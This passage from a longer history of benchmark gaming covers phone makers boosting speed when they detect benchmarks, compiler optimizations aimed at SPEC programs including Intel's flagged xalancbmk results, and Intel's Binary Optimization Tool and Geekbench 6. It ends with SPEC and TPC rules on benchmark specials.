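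OnePlus and Samsung had a more reasonable aim when they slowed down apps, since most people would give up some speed for a cooler phone and longer battery life. OnePlus said it had acted on user complaints after the OnePlus 9 series launched in March 2021. Frumusanu replied that results published before the launch already showed the slowdown. OnePlus also didn't explain why it had singled out particular apps or kept quiet about it. In Frumusanu's browsing test, the OnePlus phone lasted 11.75 hours, while a Samsung Galaxy S21 Ultra running at full speed lasted 13.98. This doesn't refute OnePlus, because its phone might have done even worse without the limits, and only a comparison of the same phone with and without them could settle that.

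Samsung said that GOS prevented overheating in games and, according to Android Authority (2022), that it did not limit processor speed in other apps. Renaming 3DMark as a game can't disprove the second claim, because it shows only how the phone treats games. Against the first claim, one user quoted in PhoneArena's *Samsung found to be limiting the performance of its smartphones* (2022) reported that GOS slowed games even when the phone wasn't hot. A limit based on temperature would also have applied to any benchmark that heated the phone as much. Primate Labs, quoted in TechSpot's *Geekbench bans four generations of Galaxy devices over benchmark manipulation* (2022), similarly objected that GOS relied on "application identifiers and not application behavior".

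Phone makers can offer both speed and battery life honestly by letting the owner choose. By 2018 Meizu's phones showed a confirmation prompt before entering a special power mode for benchmarks. Huawei planned to open its performance mode to users, and Samsung promised a performance option for games after the GOS affair. Oppo's high-performance mode came with a warning that the phone would overheat. Frumusanu thought that mode was useless for everyday use but a good compromise, because reviewers could test the phone in its normal state and owners could still aim for high scores.

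A hidden automatic boost turned up again in 2026. UL Solutions confirmed to Android Authority that Nubia's REDMAGIC 11 Pro gaming phones performed up to 24% better in the public version of 3DMark than in a disguised one, and that the faster mode came on by default when the phone detected the benchmark. Nubia's defense was much like OnePlus's nine years earlier: benchmarks indicate potential performance under "controlled, high-load conditions", according to Android Authority's *These gaming phones got busted for cheating* (2026). The phones' liquid cooling may let them sustain more speed than most, but it doesn't explain the gap, because both versions of 3DMark ran on the same phones with the same cooling.

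## Intel's compiler and the flagged SPEC CPU 2017 results, 2024

A compiler that favors one benchmark leaves less evidence than a boosted phone, which reviewers could catch by its heat and clock speed. SPEC banned such compiler optimizations in the 1990s but did not settle how narrow an optimization had to be to fall under the ban. Compilers then produced huge gains on 179.art and 462.libquantum, two programs in later SPEC suites, and SPEC seems to have let those gains stand. In 2024 it ruled against Intel over a much smaller gain, in a case covering more than 2,600 published results.

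### Rearranging the data of 179.art

SPEC CPU 2000 included 179.art, which simulates a neural network that recognizes images. Programs like this often store data as a long list of records, each holding several numbers. A loop may need only one number from each record, but the processor fetches memory in chunks, so it also loads neighboring numbers that the loop doesn't use.

A compiler can avoid this waste by giving each kind of number its own list. Here each record holds two numbers, a and b:

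```
Records:          a b   a b   a b   a b
Separate lists:   a a a a       b b b b
```

A loop that reads only the b's now fetches half as much data. With eight numbers in each record, it could fetch as little as an eighth. Compiler writers call this structure peeling. They also call it the "art hack" because it helps 179.art, according to *reorder class data members to minimize space waste* (pinskia, 2007). The same post lists Sun, Intel and probably IBM as companies whose compilers did it.

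McCalpin (2003) reported in *Sun breaks another SPEC benchmark* that the art hack made the program 7.1 times as fast on early 900 MHz Sun systems. The floating-point suite had 14 programs, so this one change would have raised the overall score by 15%.

Structure peeling is a real, published technique, but many programs don't qualify for it. Chakrabarti and Chow, in *Structure Layout Optimizations in the Open64 Compiler*, list the checks their compiler makes first. For instance, it leaves a record unchanged if the program takes the address of one of its fields or passes the record to code the compiler can't analyze. The compiler also has to analyze the whole program at once, which suits SPEC's programs well because they come as complete source code.

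The technique may not help even where it is safe. When developers of the free compiler GCC tried it, 179.art ran 44% faster, according to GCC's *struct-reorg optimization* (2007), but two other programs whose records the compiler peeled ran no faster or slower. GCC's developers later removed their data-layout optimizations. In a 2019 discussion on GCC's mailing list, one of them dismissed a related trick as useful only for benchmarks but thought splitting records could be worthwhile. Companies that sell processors have been more interested in these optimizations. Huawei's *A Novel Data Layout Optimization in BiSheng Compiler* (2023) describes them as "critical for SPEC CPU benchmarks".

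SPEC published Sun's results and seems never to have ruled against the art hack.

### How many versions must a compiler recognize?

Sun's compiler soon produced a second large gain, on 171.swim, which simulates shallow water on a square grid. The program normally reads its grid from main memory at every time step. McCalpin thought Sun was using time-skewing, which runs several time steps on part of the grid while that part is in the cache. Time-skewing resembles the cache blocking that sped up matrix300, but it reorders the work across time as well as space.

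This made swim 4.6 times as fast. McCalpin calculated that the two optimizations together had multiplied Sun's score by about 1.28, the fourteenth root of 7.1 × 4.6. By then he worked for Sun's competitor IBM, but he also knew the subject well, having co-written a report on time-skewing.

McCalpin accepted that the optimization was valid. He objected that programmers could write the same equations in many ways, and a compiler would recognize only some of them. Customers would find it almost impossible to tell whether their own code qualified. He wrote that a vendor might not have to cover every version, but asked, "how many is enough to avoid the label 'benchmark special'?"

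IBM had faced the same question with its own compiler. McCalpin (2001), in *Has Sun broken SPECfp2k?*, described a loop in swim that checks whether the simulation has gone wrong. A scientist would run it once every few hundred steps, but SPEC's version ran it at every step. It also had an extra line that stopped many compilers from reading the data in an efficient order, and most of the affected machines lost at least half their speed. McCalpin would have fixed a customer's program by hand, but he couldn't edit SPEC's source code, so IBM spent far more money teaching its compiler to recognize loops of that form. He wasn't sure the result counted as general-purpose either.

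Compiler teams are under pressure to do well on a fixed set of programs that they can't change, so they naturally end up writing narrow optimizations. Intel wasn't trying to deceive anyone.

### The 7,860 score on 462.libquantum

The program 462.libquantum, from SPEC CPU 2006, simulates a quantum computer. According to SPEC's *462.libquantum*, the libquantum library includes Shor's algorithm, a method for factoring large numbers.

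*Apple A12 SPEC CPU2006 results* (Ertl, 2018) lists scores for two similar Intel server chips. AnandTech tested the first chip, and the scores for the second come from an official SPEC result of late 2017. Both sets of scores are speed ratios.

| Program | Xeon 8176, AnandTech | Xeon Gold 6146, official result | Second ÷ first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 462.libquantum | 102 | 7,860 | 77 |
| 456.hmmer | 35 | 110 | 3.1 |
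| 429.mcf | 43 | 88 | 2.0 |
| 400.perlbench | 50 | 53 | 1.1 |
| 471.omnetpp | 41 | 41 | 1.0 |

The second chip had a higher clock speed, but the hardware could not explain a factor of 77 on one program. Ertl blamed "compiler effects that broke libquantum".

In Ertl's list, the official result's 12 ratios have a geometric mean of about 84. If the libquantum ratio were 102 instead of 7,860, the mean would be about 59. That one program therefore raised the score by roughly 44%, about as much as a tenfold gain on matrix300 added to the floating-point score of SPEC's first suite.

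How the compiler did this is less clear than for 179.art. *A Detailed Historical and Statistical Analysis of the Influence of Hardware Artifacts* (2024) identifies an inner loop that compilers can optimize, and finds that libquantum's score depended more on the number of cores than other programs' scores did. This suggests that compilers were dividing the loop between cores. But using more cores can't be the whole explanation, because a four-core Xeon in Ertl's list scored 2,400, nearly 24 times AnandTech's figure.

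SPEC again published the results, then left libquantum out of SPEC CPU 2017. It had retired matrix300 and eqntott in the same way. Dropping a benchmark let SPEC avoid deciding whether a vendor had broken the rules.

### SPEC rules against Intel

SPEC CPU 2017 has two integer suites of ten programs each. The speed suite runs one copy of a program at a time, while the rate suite runs many copies at once and measures how much work the machine completes. Both include Xalan, an open-source program that converts XML, a common format for structured data, into web pages or other text. SPEC calls the two versions 623.xalancbmk_s (speed) and 523.xalancbmk_r (rate).

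In early 2024 SPEC added a notice to every result that it considered affected by an optimization in Intel's oneAPI compiler. One was a result for an xFusion server that SPEC (2023) had published the previous April. SPEC ruled that the compiler had used "a priori knowledge of the SPEC code and dataset" to speed up the xalancbmk benchmark, through a transformation that few other programs could benefit from. It decided to publish no more results that used the optimization, but to keep the old ones in its database "for historical reference".

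ServeTheHome's *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization* (2024) drew wider attention to the notices in February. The site soon raised its count to more than 2,500, and Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks* reported more than 2,600. Most of the results seemed to be for Intel's Sapphire Rapids server chips, launched in 2023, but the xFusion server had a chip from 2021.

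Some reports overstated SPEC's action. Neowin's *Intel again accused of faking true CPU performance* said that SPEC had removed the results, but the xFusion page still shows the original score of 282, with the notice further down among the compiler notes.

SPEC didn't explain what the transformation did, and the details have never become public. One of the compiler options on the xFusion page controls how the compiler lays out data in memory, so the transformation might have been related to the art hack. That is only a guess, since an ordinary option can switch on many different optimizations.

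The reference to SPEC's dataset is the most serious part of the ruling. As an invented example, suppose a compiler writer knows that no label in SPEC's test documents is longer than eight characters. The compiler could then replace Xalan's general routine for comparing labels with one that compares eight characters in a single step. SPEC's test would run faster and give the right answers, but Xalan would process documents with longer labels no faster, or would process them incorrectly if the compiler had left out a check. NVIDIA's clip planes in 3DMark03 also depended on advance knowledge, in that case of the camera's path.

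A reader commenting at Tom's Hardware argued that if xalancbmk represents real work, then Intel sped up real work, and if it doesn't, the benchmark is useless. But a benchmark can represent a class of programs even when a particular optimization works on only one of them. Even people who use Xalan to convert documents might not have benefited if Intel's optimization relied on SPEC's data.

### Which versions, and who found out

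Tom's Hardware, citing the Linux hardware site Phoronix, listed versions 2022.0 to 2023.0 of the compiler as affected. The xFusion result used version 2022.1. Intel built that version in March 2022 and xFusion ran its test in March 2023, so the optimization was in use for at least a year.

ServeTheHome found no notices on the results it checked from version 2023.2.3. Server makers generally used that version for Emerald Rapids, Intel's next generation of chips, so Intel had dropped the optimization before SPEC announced its ruling. SPEC's copy of the xFusion page, which includes the notice, dates from January 29, 2024.

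Nobody has documented how the problem was discovered. Morphy, in *Intel appears to have pulled a fast one on benchmark tests*, attributed the discovery to an internal SPEC audit but named no source. ServeTheHome suspected that people had found and discussed the optimization well before the notices appeared, which would explain why Intel had already removed it. A reader there suggested Intel might have removed it for security reasons instead, but admitted this was pure conjecture.

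The reports by Tom's Hardware, ServeTheHome and Morphy at TechSpot also include no response from Intel. SPEC published its verdict but not its evidence. Without that evidence or an account from Intel, outsiders can't judge whether Intel wrote the optimization for SPEC's program or wrote something broader that turned out to help little else.

### What 9% and 4% mean

Tom's Hardware reported that the optimization could raise SPEC's integer score by 9%, a figure that came from Michael Larabel of Phoronix. Morphy's fuller account shows that this figure applies only to the speed suite. Larabel estimated a gain of about 4% for the rate suite.

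With ten programs in each suite, raising the change in the overall score to the tenth power gives the gain on xalancbmk itself.

| Suite | Estimated rise in score | Calculation | Implied gain on xalancbmk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 9% | 1.09¹⁰ = 2.37 | 2.4 times as fast |
| Rate | 4% | 1.04¹⁰ = 1.48 | 1.5 times as fast |

Published results give a rough check on the rate figure. ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* compared an HPE server using the old compiler with a Dell server using a newer chip and the new compiler. The two chips had nearly identical cores, and the newer one had a higher clock speed. The Dell server scored higher on nine of the ten programs and clearly lower on xalancbmk.

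Two xFusion servers show the same pattern. SPEC (2024) published a result for a newer model tested that April, after the ruling. Both servers ran 64 copies of each program. The running times for five of the ten programs follow.

| Program | Flagged result, March 2023 | Newer server, April 2024 | Change in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500.perlbench_r | 535 s | 489 s | +9% |
| 502.gcc_r | 400 s | 352 s | +14% |
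| 505.mcf_r | 219 s | 212 s | +3% |
| 520.omnetpp_r | 463 s | 382 s | +21% |
| 523.xalancbmk_r | 150 s | 172 s | −13% |

The newer server was about 12% faster on average across the first four programs. If xalancbmk had improved by the same amount with the old optimization still in place, it would have taken about 134 seconds. It actually took 172, so the optimization was apparently making it about 1.3 times as fast, which would raise the overall score by 2.5%. Using omnetpp's 21% improvement instead gives 3.3%. This estimate is crude, because the servers had different chips and programs respond differently to new hardware, but it suggests that 4% is closer to the top of the range than the middle.

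A gain of a few percent is tiny compared with the gain on libquantum, but it could still change the order of two servers with similar scores, and it helped only Intel. ServeTheHome saw no AMD results among those flagged, which is unsurprising since few companies would use Intel's compiler to test an AMD chip. The optimization also made Intel's later progress look smaller, because buyers would have been comparing Emerald Rapids with inflated scores for Sapphire Rapids.

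### Why it lasted

SPEC checks a program's output, and the output was correct. The score didn't look suspicious either, since xalancbmk's ratio of 449 in the flagged xFusion result was only the fourth highest of the ten. By contrast, matrix300's ratio had stood out in IBM's results, and libquantum's was even more obvious. A reader would have needed results from a compiler without the optimization to see that anything was wrong.

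xFusion submitted only a base result, which is supposed to exclude expert tuning for each program. But the tuning was built into the compiler, so the list of compiler options did not reveal it. Anyone who followed the base rules with this compiler would have got the inflated score.

Intel distributed the compiler without its full source code, so outsiders couldn't look for the optimization in the source. They could have examined the machine code the compiler produced, or made small changes to Xalan and its input documents and timed the program again, as Nullstone had done for eqntott. But both methods take skill and a reason to suspect one program out of ten.

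The companies that ran the tests, mostly server makers such as Dell, HPE and xFusion, needed scores for their machines and had little reason to examine Intel's software. The xFusion page states that the programs were compiled on a different computer with an older Intel chip. The name of the test's configuration file includes the date Intel built the compiler, which suggests that xFusion was using a ready-made kit. A tester using such a kit could follow every instruction in good faith and still publish a misleading result.

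Server makers kept using Intel's compiler after the ruling. SPEC (2026) lists a result from July 2026 that used version 2024.1 of the compiler. SPEC retired the CPU 2017 suite that November. SPEC flagged the Sapphire Rapids scores after Intel had launched the next generation of processors, so buyers had been using those scores without a warning for most of the time they mattered.

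## Intel's Binary Optimization Tool and Geekbench 6, 2026

Intel's next benchmark dispute involved a feature it had announced, unlike the hidden optimization that its compiler had applied while building a benchmark in the SPEC case. In March 2026 Intel released the Binary Optimization Tool (BOT), which speeds up binaries, the files of machine instructions that customers install, after other companies have compiled them. Intel (2026) listed 12 games that the tool could speed up and one other program, "Geekbench 6.3+ (Proof of Concept)". The tool worked on 13 new processors from two families, Arrow Lake Refresh and Panther Lake, and customers had to turn it on themselves.

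### How the tool changes a finished program

Developers usually ship one binary for all x86 processors, the family of compatible chips that includes most of Intel's and AMD's products, and that binary may suit some chips better than others. Tom's Hardware's *Intel’s Binary Optimization Tool tested and explained* says Intel wanted to fix this without asking each developer for another version. Intel runs a program on a processor whose built-in counters record where the program loses time, for example by waiting for data that isn't in the cache. Intel then works out changes for that program and sends them to customers in a driver package, according to Wccftech's *Intel Details the Binary Optimization Tool*. The tool alters the program's instructions in memory when the customer runs it.

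In an interview with the site Tweakers, reposted in allcom.se's *Discussion*, Intel's Robert Hallock gave the example of a program that checks a value and jumps to an error handler if the value is too low:

```
Original order              Rearranged order
check the value             check the value
handle the error (rare)     do the normal work
do the normal work          ...
                            handle the error (rare)
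```

A processor loads instructions in chunks and starts on the likely next ones before it knows whether it will need them. In the program's original order, error-handling code that almost never runs takes up space in the cache. Moving that code elsewhere leaves room for useful instructions, and the program can still run it if an error occurs.

This works only if Intel knows which path is rare, so it has to watch the program run. Mike Chynoweth, also of Intel, said in the same interview that Intel's hardware counters slowed a program by less than 1%. The older method, adding logging code to the program, slowed it at least threefold, which could create bottlenecks that the normal program didn't have.

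Tom's Hardware tested ten of the 12 games and found average gains of 8.3% on one new desktop chip and 7.5% on another. *Shadow of the Tomb Raider* ran 18% faster on the second chip, while *Tiny Tina's Wonderlands* gained only 0.5%. Power use rose by a watt or two at most, so the chips, unlike the boosted phones, didn't gain speed by running hotter.

### A warning on every result

Primate Labs, which makes Geekbench, objected almost immediately. *Geekbench 6 and Intel's Binary Optimization Tool* (Poole, 2026), published on March 24, reported that some workloads scored up to 40% higher with the tool and overall scores rose up to 8%. Intel had not publicly documented the tool's techniques, so Primate Labs couldn't tell how widely they would apply to other software.

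Primate Labs also couldn't tell whether someone had turned the tool on before running Geekbench, so it put the same notice on every Geekbench 6 processor result from a chip that supported the tool. The notice warned that the result "may be invalid" because software that modifies programs could run on that computer.

The warning was a blunt remedy because the tool was off by default, so it must have appeared on many results that didn't use the tool. SPEC could identify suspect results in 2024 because each one listed the compiler and its version, but Geekbench results didn't record whether BOT was on. Primate Labs called the warning a workaround and hoped it would be temporary. Without it, tuned and untuned scores would have appeared together with nothing to distinguish them, which would have been worse for anyone comparing an Intel chip with an AMD one.

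### A new version without the gain

About a week later, Primate Labs published a more careful investigation. The company ran two versions of the benchmark on an MSI laptop with a Panther Lake chip, the Core Ultra 9 386H. Version 6.7 had not yet been released. Club386's *Geekbench is unhappy about Intel’s Binary Optimisation due to potentially inflated scores* gives the results.

| Test | BOT off | BOT on | Change |
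|---|---|---|---|
| Geekbench 6.3, single-core | 2,955 | 3,119 | +5.5% |
| Geekbench 6.3, multi-core | 16,786 | 17,705 | +5.5% |
| Geekbench 6.7, single-core | 2,938 | 2,937 | 0.0% |
| Geekbench 6.7, multi-core | 16,892 | 17,045 | +0.9% |

Tom's Hardware's *Geekbench investigates up to 30% jump with Intel's iBOT* reports uneven gains in version 6.3. Several workloads gained nothing, while one that removes objects from photos ran 24.6% faster and one called HDR, which produces images with a wide range of brightness, ran 28.5% faster. The 40% and 8% in the first post were maximums. On Intel's new desktop chips, Tom's Hardware had measured overall gains of about 5% on one core and 3% on several.

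Comparing the two versions worked like a renaming test. With the tool off, their scores were within 1% of each other, and Primate Labs treats them as fully comparable. Turning the tool on sped up only the old version. Primate Labs found that BOT calculated a checksum, a short number derived from a file's contents, for each program it ran. Changing even one byte of a file almost certainly changes its checksum, so the tool apparently failed to recognize version 6.7.

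This proves that BOT identified a particular copy of Geekbench, but Intel had never hidden that the tool worked from a list. The check also has a good technical reason, because if a tool replaces instructions at known places in a file and an update moves those instructions, the replacements could crash the program. Because of the check, customers may lose the benefit whenever a supported game is updated, until Intel supports the new version.

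A renaming test can't show whether the tool's methods are general. Hallock said the tool was built from generic modules that dealt with problems found in all kinds of code. Even if that is true, the tool would have failed on version 6.7 because Intel hadn't prepared changes for that file. But customers can't use the modules on their own programs, so they get the speed-up only on the programs on Intel's list.

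### One instruction for eight numbers

Primate Labs then ran the HDR workload 100 times under Intel's Software Development Emulator, which can count the instructions a processor executes, to find out what BOT had changed. It sorted some of these instructions into scalar and vector.

A scalar instruction works on one value at a time, and a vector instruction does the same operation on several values at once. Suppose a program has to double the brightness of eight pixels:

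```
Scalar: eight instructions        Vector: one instruction
p1 = p1 * 2                       (p1 ... p8) = (p1 ... p8) * 2
p2 = p2 * 2
...
p8 = p8 * 2
```

Both versions do eight multiplications, but the vector version is usually much faster because modern processors have wide arithmetic units that can do all eight together. Converting scalar code to vector code is called vectorization. Compilers can vectorize some code automatically, but they often leave code scalar because they can't prove that the conversion is safe. For example, if each pixel's new value depended on the previous pixel's new value, the program couldn't simply calculate all eight at once.

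The table combines Tom's Hardware's counts of scalar and vector instructions with totals from *Intel BOT Shows Deep Vectorization Gains and Changes How Benchmarks Are Interpreted* (2026).

| Instructions in the test | BOT off | BOT on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 220 billion | 84.6 billion | −62% |
| Vector | 1.25 billion | 18.3 billion | 14.6 times as many |
| All instructions | about 1,260 billion | about 1,080 billion | −14% |

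The scalar and vector rows cover less than a fifth of the total. The rest presumably includes jumps, memory operations and other instructions that Primate Labs didn't put in either group.

BOT removed about 135 billion scalar instructions and added about 17 billion vector ones, or one for every 7.9 removed. This fits Primate Labs' explanation, quoted in PC Gamer's *Geekbench says enabling Intel BOT paints an 'unrealistic picture' of CPU performance*, that the tool was replacing instructions that handled one value with instructions that handled eight. The exchange accounts for about two-thirds of the fall in total instructions. Some of the rest may come from reduced loop overhead, since a loop that handles eight pixels per round needs only an eighth as many rounds.

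Fewer instructions explain only part of the speed-up. If the average instruction had taken as long as before, a 14% cut would have made the workload about 17% faster instead of 28.5%. The processor must also have executed the remaining instructions about 10% faster. Intel said the tool improved the ordering of the code, which could be part of the reason.

### What Intel had disclosed

Intel was far more open than the companies in the earlier cases. Geekbench was on its public list, and HotHardware's *Geekbench Warns Intel's New Optimization Tool Can Skew CPU Benchmark Results* describes Intel's guide for reviewers as very up-front about this and "almost apologetic". Users had to open a separate Intel program and select its advanced mode to turn the tool on. Hallock told Tweakers that this caution was deliberate because Intel knew how switching on a feature and getting a higher benchmark score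 would look.

He also said that BOT skipped none of the program's work, and that Intel's engineers left in any unnecessary calculations they noticed. That sets the tool apart from NVIDIA's 3DMark03 drivers and from the compilers that deleted unused work in the 1980s. According to Intel, the program's output was unchanged. Primate Labs' published complaint was about comparability, not wrong answers.

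Intel's description of the method was less complete. Primate Labs said that Intel's public documents mentioned only reordering and not vectorization, which is a much bigger change. TweakTown's *Intel's iBOT does more than code rearrangement* reports that Intel had said the tool didn't skip any instructions. Taken literally, this is hard to reconcile with a 14% fall in the number of instructions executed, although no arithmetic is skipped if one vector instruction does the work of eight scalar ones. A week before the investigation, PC Gamer's writer had relied on Intel's description and told readers that the tool essentially reordered instructions. Afterward, he called the difference "something of a concern".

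The omission matters because gains from the two techniques carry over to other programs differently. Many programs contain rarely used code in places that slow them down, so a gain from reordering might indicate what Intel could do for them. Vectorization helps a lot in image processing but very little in a program full of unpredictable decisions. A reviewer who knew that HDR's 28.5% gain came mainly from vectorization would expect a similar gain only in programs with the same kind of unvectorized arithmetic.

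### Would ordinary programs gain?

Primate Labs' main objection was that Geekbench should predict how a processor runs typical software. It said it had included varied and sometimes less than ideal code because real programs contain such code. BOT replaced this with code tuned for one maker's processors, so the score measured "peak rather than typical performance", as Tom's Hardware quoted the company. A customer who bought the chip to edit photos in an unsupported program would not get the 28.5% gain.

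HotHardware thought the warning was a little unfair. It argued that owners of a supported chip had no reason not to use the tool, so scores with BOT on showed the processors' real performance. This argument holds for the supported games, whose players do get higher frame rates. The average gain in the games Tom's Hardware tested was larger than the gain in Geekbench. But HotHardware also thought it was fair to argue that, with so few supported programs, scores with BOT on didn't represent most software.

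BOT also delays a program's startup, which Geekbench's score leaves out because the delay comes before the benchmark starts timing. The first time Primate Labs ran version 6.3 with BOT on, the program took 40 seconds to start, and later runs started two seconds late. At a 5.5% gain in speed, a program needs about 38 seconds of computing to make up for a two-second delay, and nearly 13 minutes to make up for the 40-second one. Someone who plays a game all evening would make up the lost time, but someone who opens a small program to convert one photo wouldn't. Version 6.7 also started two seconds late but ran no faster, according to a forum summary by Jimmyjames in *Intel Binary Optimisation and Geekbench warning*.

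Some readers blamed Geekbench instead. One commenter at Tom's Hardware said that HDR processing and object removal are standard uses for vector instructions, and was surprised that Primate Labs hadn't vectorized them more thoroughly. If commercial photo editors already use vector code, the higher score might better reflect how the chip runs them. The criticism is reasonable, but it supports improving the benchmark's code for everyone rather than accepting BOT scores. BOT improved the code only on selected Intel chips, so an AMD processor with equally good vector units still had to run the scalar version.

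PC Gamer's *I've tested Intel's new Binary Optimization Tool* compares BOT to graphics drivers that replace shaders in particular games. For the 12 games, BOT is about as easy to defend as an openly announced driver profile. Geekbench is different because its only purpose is to measure performance, which is why The FPS Review's *Geekbench Flags Intel iBOT Results as Potentially Invalid* brings up Quake and "Quack". The two cases are only loosely similar, since ATI hid its change and lowered the picture quality.

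Hallock defended the choice of Geekbench as a demonstration. He told Tom's Hardware that Intel wanted to show what its standard modules could do outside games, and that a real application, such as the compiler Clang, might gain a different amount. A real application would therefore have made a better demonstration. Chynoweth told Tweakers that Intel had used similar methods with the developer of V-Ray, a program that film studios use to render images. The work made V-Ray more than 15% faster on average, which benefited paying customers.

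Chynoweth also said that Intel mainly used BOT where it couldn't work with a game's developers, as with *Shadow of the Tomb Raider*, which is no longer in active development. Geekbench, however, was still getting regular updates. The list of games also leaned toward software that reviewers measure. Tom's Hardware suspected that Intel had included *Cyberpunk 2077*, which gained just 1.8% on one of its chips, because it is so often used in PC benchmarks. A review that used mostly supported games would overstate the typical player's gain, even if every frame rate in it were accurate.

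### Tools that anyone can use

A post-link optimizer improves a program after linking, the last step of building it, when the compiled pieces are joined into one file. In the discussion thread *Analyzing Geekbench 6 under Intel's BOT*, one commenter noted that two such optimizers, Meta's BOLT and Google's Propeller, were open source and had been around for more than five years.

Like Intel's BOT, BOLT starts with a record of which parts of the program run most often. It then rewrites the binary to group frequently used code together, away from rarely used code. Propeller has the same aim but uses the record in the last stages of the build, so it suits people who build their own software. BOLT and Propeller mostly rearrange code and leave the arithmetic as the compiler wrote it, whereas BOT also vectorized parts of Geekbench.

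The more important difference is that Intel chooses which programs BOT can optimize, and users can only turn it on or off for those programs. A company can run BOLT on its own software, subject to some technical requirements, without waiting for Meta to add that software to a list. It can also read BOLT's source code to see what the tool does. If a vendor published a benchmark score that used BOLT, customers could try BOLT on the programs they care about and find out whether the gain carried over.

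Several commenters asked why Intel restricted the tool if its methods were as general as Hallock said. According to Intel's support page, the company started with a few thoroughly tested programs to limit the work of checking them. Rewriting the instructions in someone else's program can expose hidden bugs, and Wccftech adds that Intel left out multiplayer games because their anti-cheat software is known to flag such changes. These are good reasons to be careful with games, but they also mean that support will spread slowly. That strengthens Primate Labs' case that a tuned Geekbench score is a poor guide to how everything else runs on a customer's computer.

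### Detection in Geekbench 6.7

In April, Primate Labs' *Geekbench 6.7* (2026) announced that the new version could detect whether BOT was on. Geekbench's online database would mark results obtained with BOT as invalid, so other results from the new version would no longer need the warning. TweakTown reported that results from version 6.6 and earlier kept the warning because those versions cannot detect BOT.

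Primate Labs had reason to invalidate runs with BOT on even though the tool made almost no difference to version 6.7, because Intel could have prepared changes for the new file at any time. NVIDIA had similarly updated its drivers after each 3DMark03 patch. Nasir explained in *Geekbench 6.7 adds Intel BOT detection to spoof out 'unrealistic' CPU scores* that Geekbench would still mark these runs invalid after Intel made such changes. By looking for the tool instead of trying to disable it, Primate Labs avoided having to change its code every few months. This approach depends on the tool being visible, so it would be much harder to apply to a secret optimization inside a driver or compiler.

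"Invalid" is a harsh word for a run that does all the work in the time reported. Primate Labs could have shown tuned and untuned scores separately, much as SPEC does with peak and base, so that buyers could see how much Intel's tuning raised the score on this one benchmark. However, a SPEC peak result comes with a list of compiler options that customers can try on their own source code, and BOT offers them nothing similar.

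HotHardware had suggested judging the tool by how well Intel maintained it, and noted that an earlier Intel feature for speeding up selected programs had received few updates. In June, Intel's *Higher FPS, Smoother Gameplay* announced support for seven more games, bringing the total to 19. It reported an average gain of 12% in the new games on a desktop chip, and Overclock3D's *Intel Expands Binary Optimisation Tool support with 7 new games* listed gains from 2% in *Metro Exodus* to 27% in *Hollow Knight: Silksong*. The update added no photo editors, compilers or other everyday applications of the kind Geekbench imitates.

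Primate Labs released Geekbench 7 in July (9to5Mac, *Geekbench 7 is out with overhauled performance tests*, 2026). Geekbench 7 has new workloads and a new program file, so the changes Intel made for Geekbench 6.3 won't work on it. Intel would have to tune the new version separately to get a similar gain.

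## How SPEC's 2026 rules separate general optimizations from benchmark specials

Primate Labs could reject runs that used Intel's tool without deciding how many other programs the tool would help. SPEC has to make that judgment, because vendors supply their own compilers and may use any optimization that is general enough. For most of SPEC's history, its rules left "general enough" vague. The rules for SPEC CPU 2026, which SPEC released on May 5, 2026, define a benchmark special and include four tests for recognizing one.

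### A class of programs larger than the suites

SPEC (2020) stated the older standard in its rules for CPU 2017. Anyone who published a result was implicitly claiming that each performance method behind it:

- generates correct code for a class of programs larger than SPEC's suites;
- makes a class of programs larger than the suites run faster;
- has the vendor's recommendation for a specified class of such programs;
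- is generally available, documented and supported;
- is safe, if it contributes to a base result.

SPEC admitted that it can be hard to tell a legitimate optimization that also speeds up its benchmarks from one that targets only them. The rules didn't specify how many programs make up a class, how much faster those programs must run, or what evidence the vendor must produce. McCalpin had asked in 2003 how many versions of a program an optimization must recognize, and the 2026 rules still didn't set a number.

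The tester had to be able to make "a credible public claim" that some class of real applications may benefit from the optimization. But a vendor can nearly always think of an application that may benefit, and outsiders would struggle to disprove the claim. SPEC ruled against Intel's xalancbmk optimization under these rules, but it had to rely on its own judgment, and a compiler writer could not have known in advance which optimizations SPEC would reject.

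### Oracle's discrete transactions

The Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC) faced the same problem with databases three decades earlier. Its first benchmark, TPC-A, released in 1989, measured how many simple bank transactions a system could process per second. Shanley (1998) recounts in *Origins of the TPC and the first 10 years* that in April 1993 the Standish Group, a consulting firm, accused Oracle of adding an option called "discrete transactions" to its database solely to inflate its TPC-A results.

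A transaction is a set of changes that a database must make completely or not at all. If a bank moves $100 between two accounts, the database must not take the money out of one without adding it to the other. Guaranteeing this takes a lot of bookkeeping, especially when many people use the same data. According to Tech Monitor, Standish said that discrete transactions bypassed many of Oracle's integrity features and kept just enough of them to run TPC-A. IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Digital had all offered results that used discrete transactions.

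Oracle replied that it had followed the specification, and Shanley grants that it had a point. The TPC required vendors to test commercially available software, which Oracle's was, and had no rule against benchmark specials. A newsgroup post from that July, *Re: Oracle threatens to sue Standish over an article* (1993), argued that such specials are "in the eye of the beholder". The poster didn't consider features of another database, Rdb, to be specials, though they too helped only with heavy updating. The objection is fair because a specialized feature can still be useful to customers with the right workload. But the post also acknowledged the complaint that discrete transactions severely restricted what programmers could do inside a transaction, which must have reduced the number of such customers.

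According to the post, the one challenge under the existing rules had failed. The TPC never decided whether the option was a benchmark special, according to Shanley. In September 1993 it passed a clause banning future specials. The clause took effect for TPC-A in June 1994, and by October Oracle had withdrawn all its results rather than test the option against it.

The clause also appears in the specification for a later benchmark, TPC-C. TPC (2010) prohibits anything whose "primary purpose" is to improve benchmark results without a corresponding use in the real world. It lists eight questions for judging a suspected special:

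1. Is it generally available, documented and supported?
2. Do restrictions limit its use outside TPC benchmarks?
3. Is it poorly integrated into the larger product?
4. Does it exploit the limited nature of the benchmark?
5. Does the vendor discourage its use, or fail to promote it?
6. Does it require unusual expertise?
7. Is the pricing unusual?
8. Do customers in the relevant market use it, or is there evidence that they will?

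No single answer settles whether an optimization is a benchmark special. Whoever judges the case has to decide whether "the clear preponderance" of the evidence points to one, but doesn't need to be certain. If Standish's description was accurate, discrete transactions would have done badly on several questions, including the second and the fourth, but Oracle's withdrawal left this untested.

Most of these questions concern facts that outsiders can check without reading source code, such as price, documentation and customers. They are less useful for compilers, because nobody buys or advertises a single compiler optimization separately, and most customers don't know which ones they are using.

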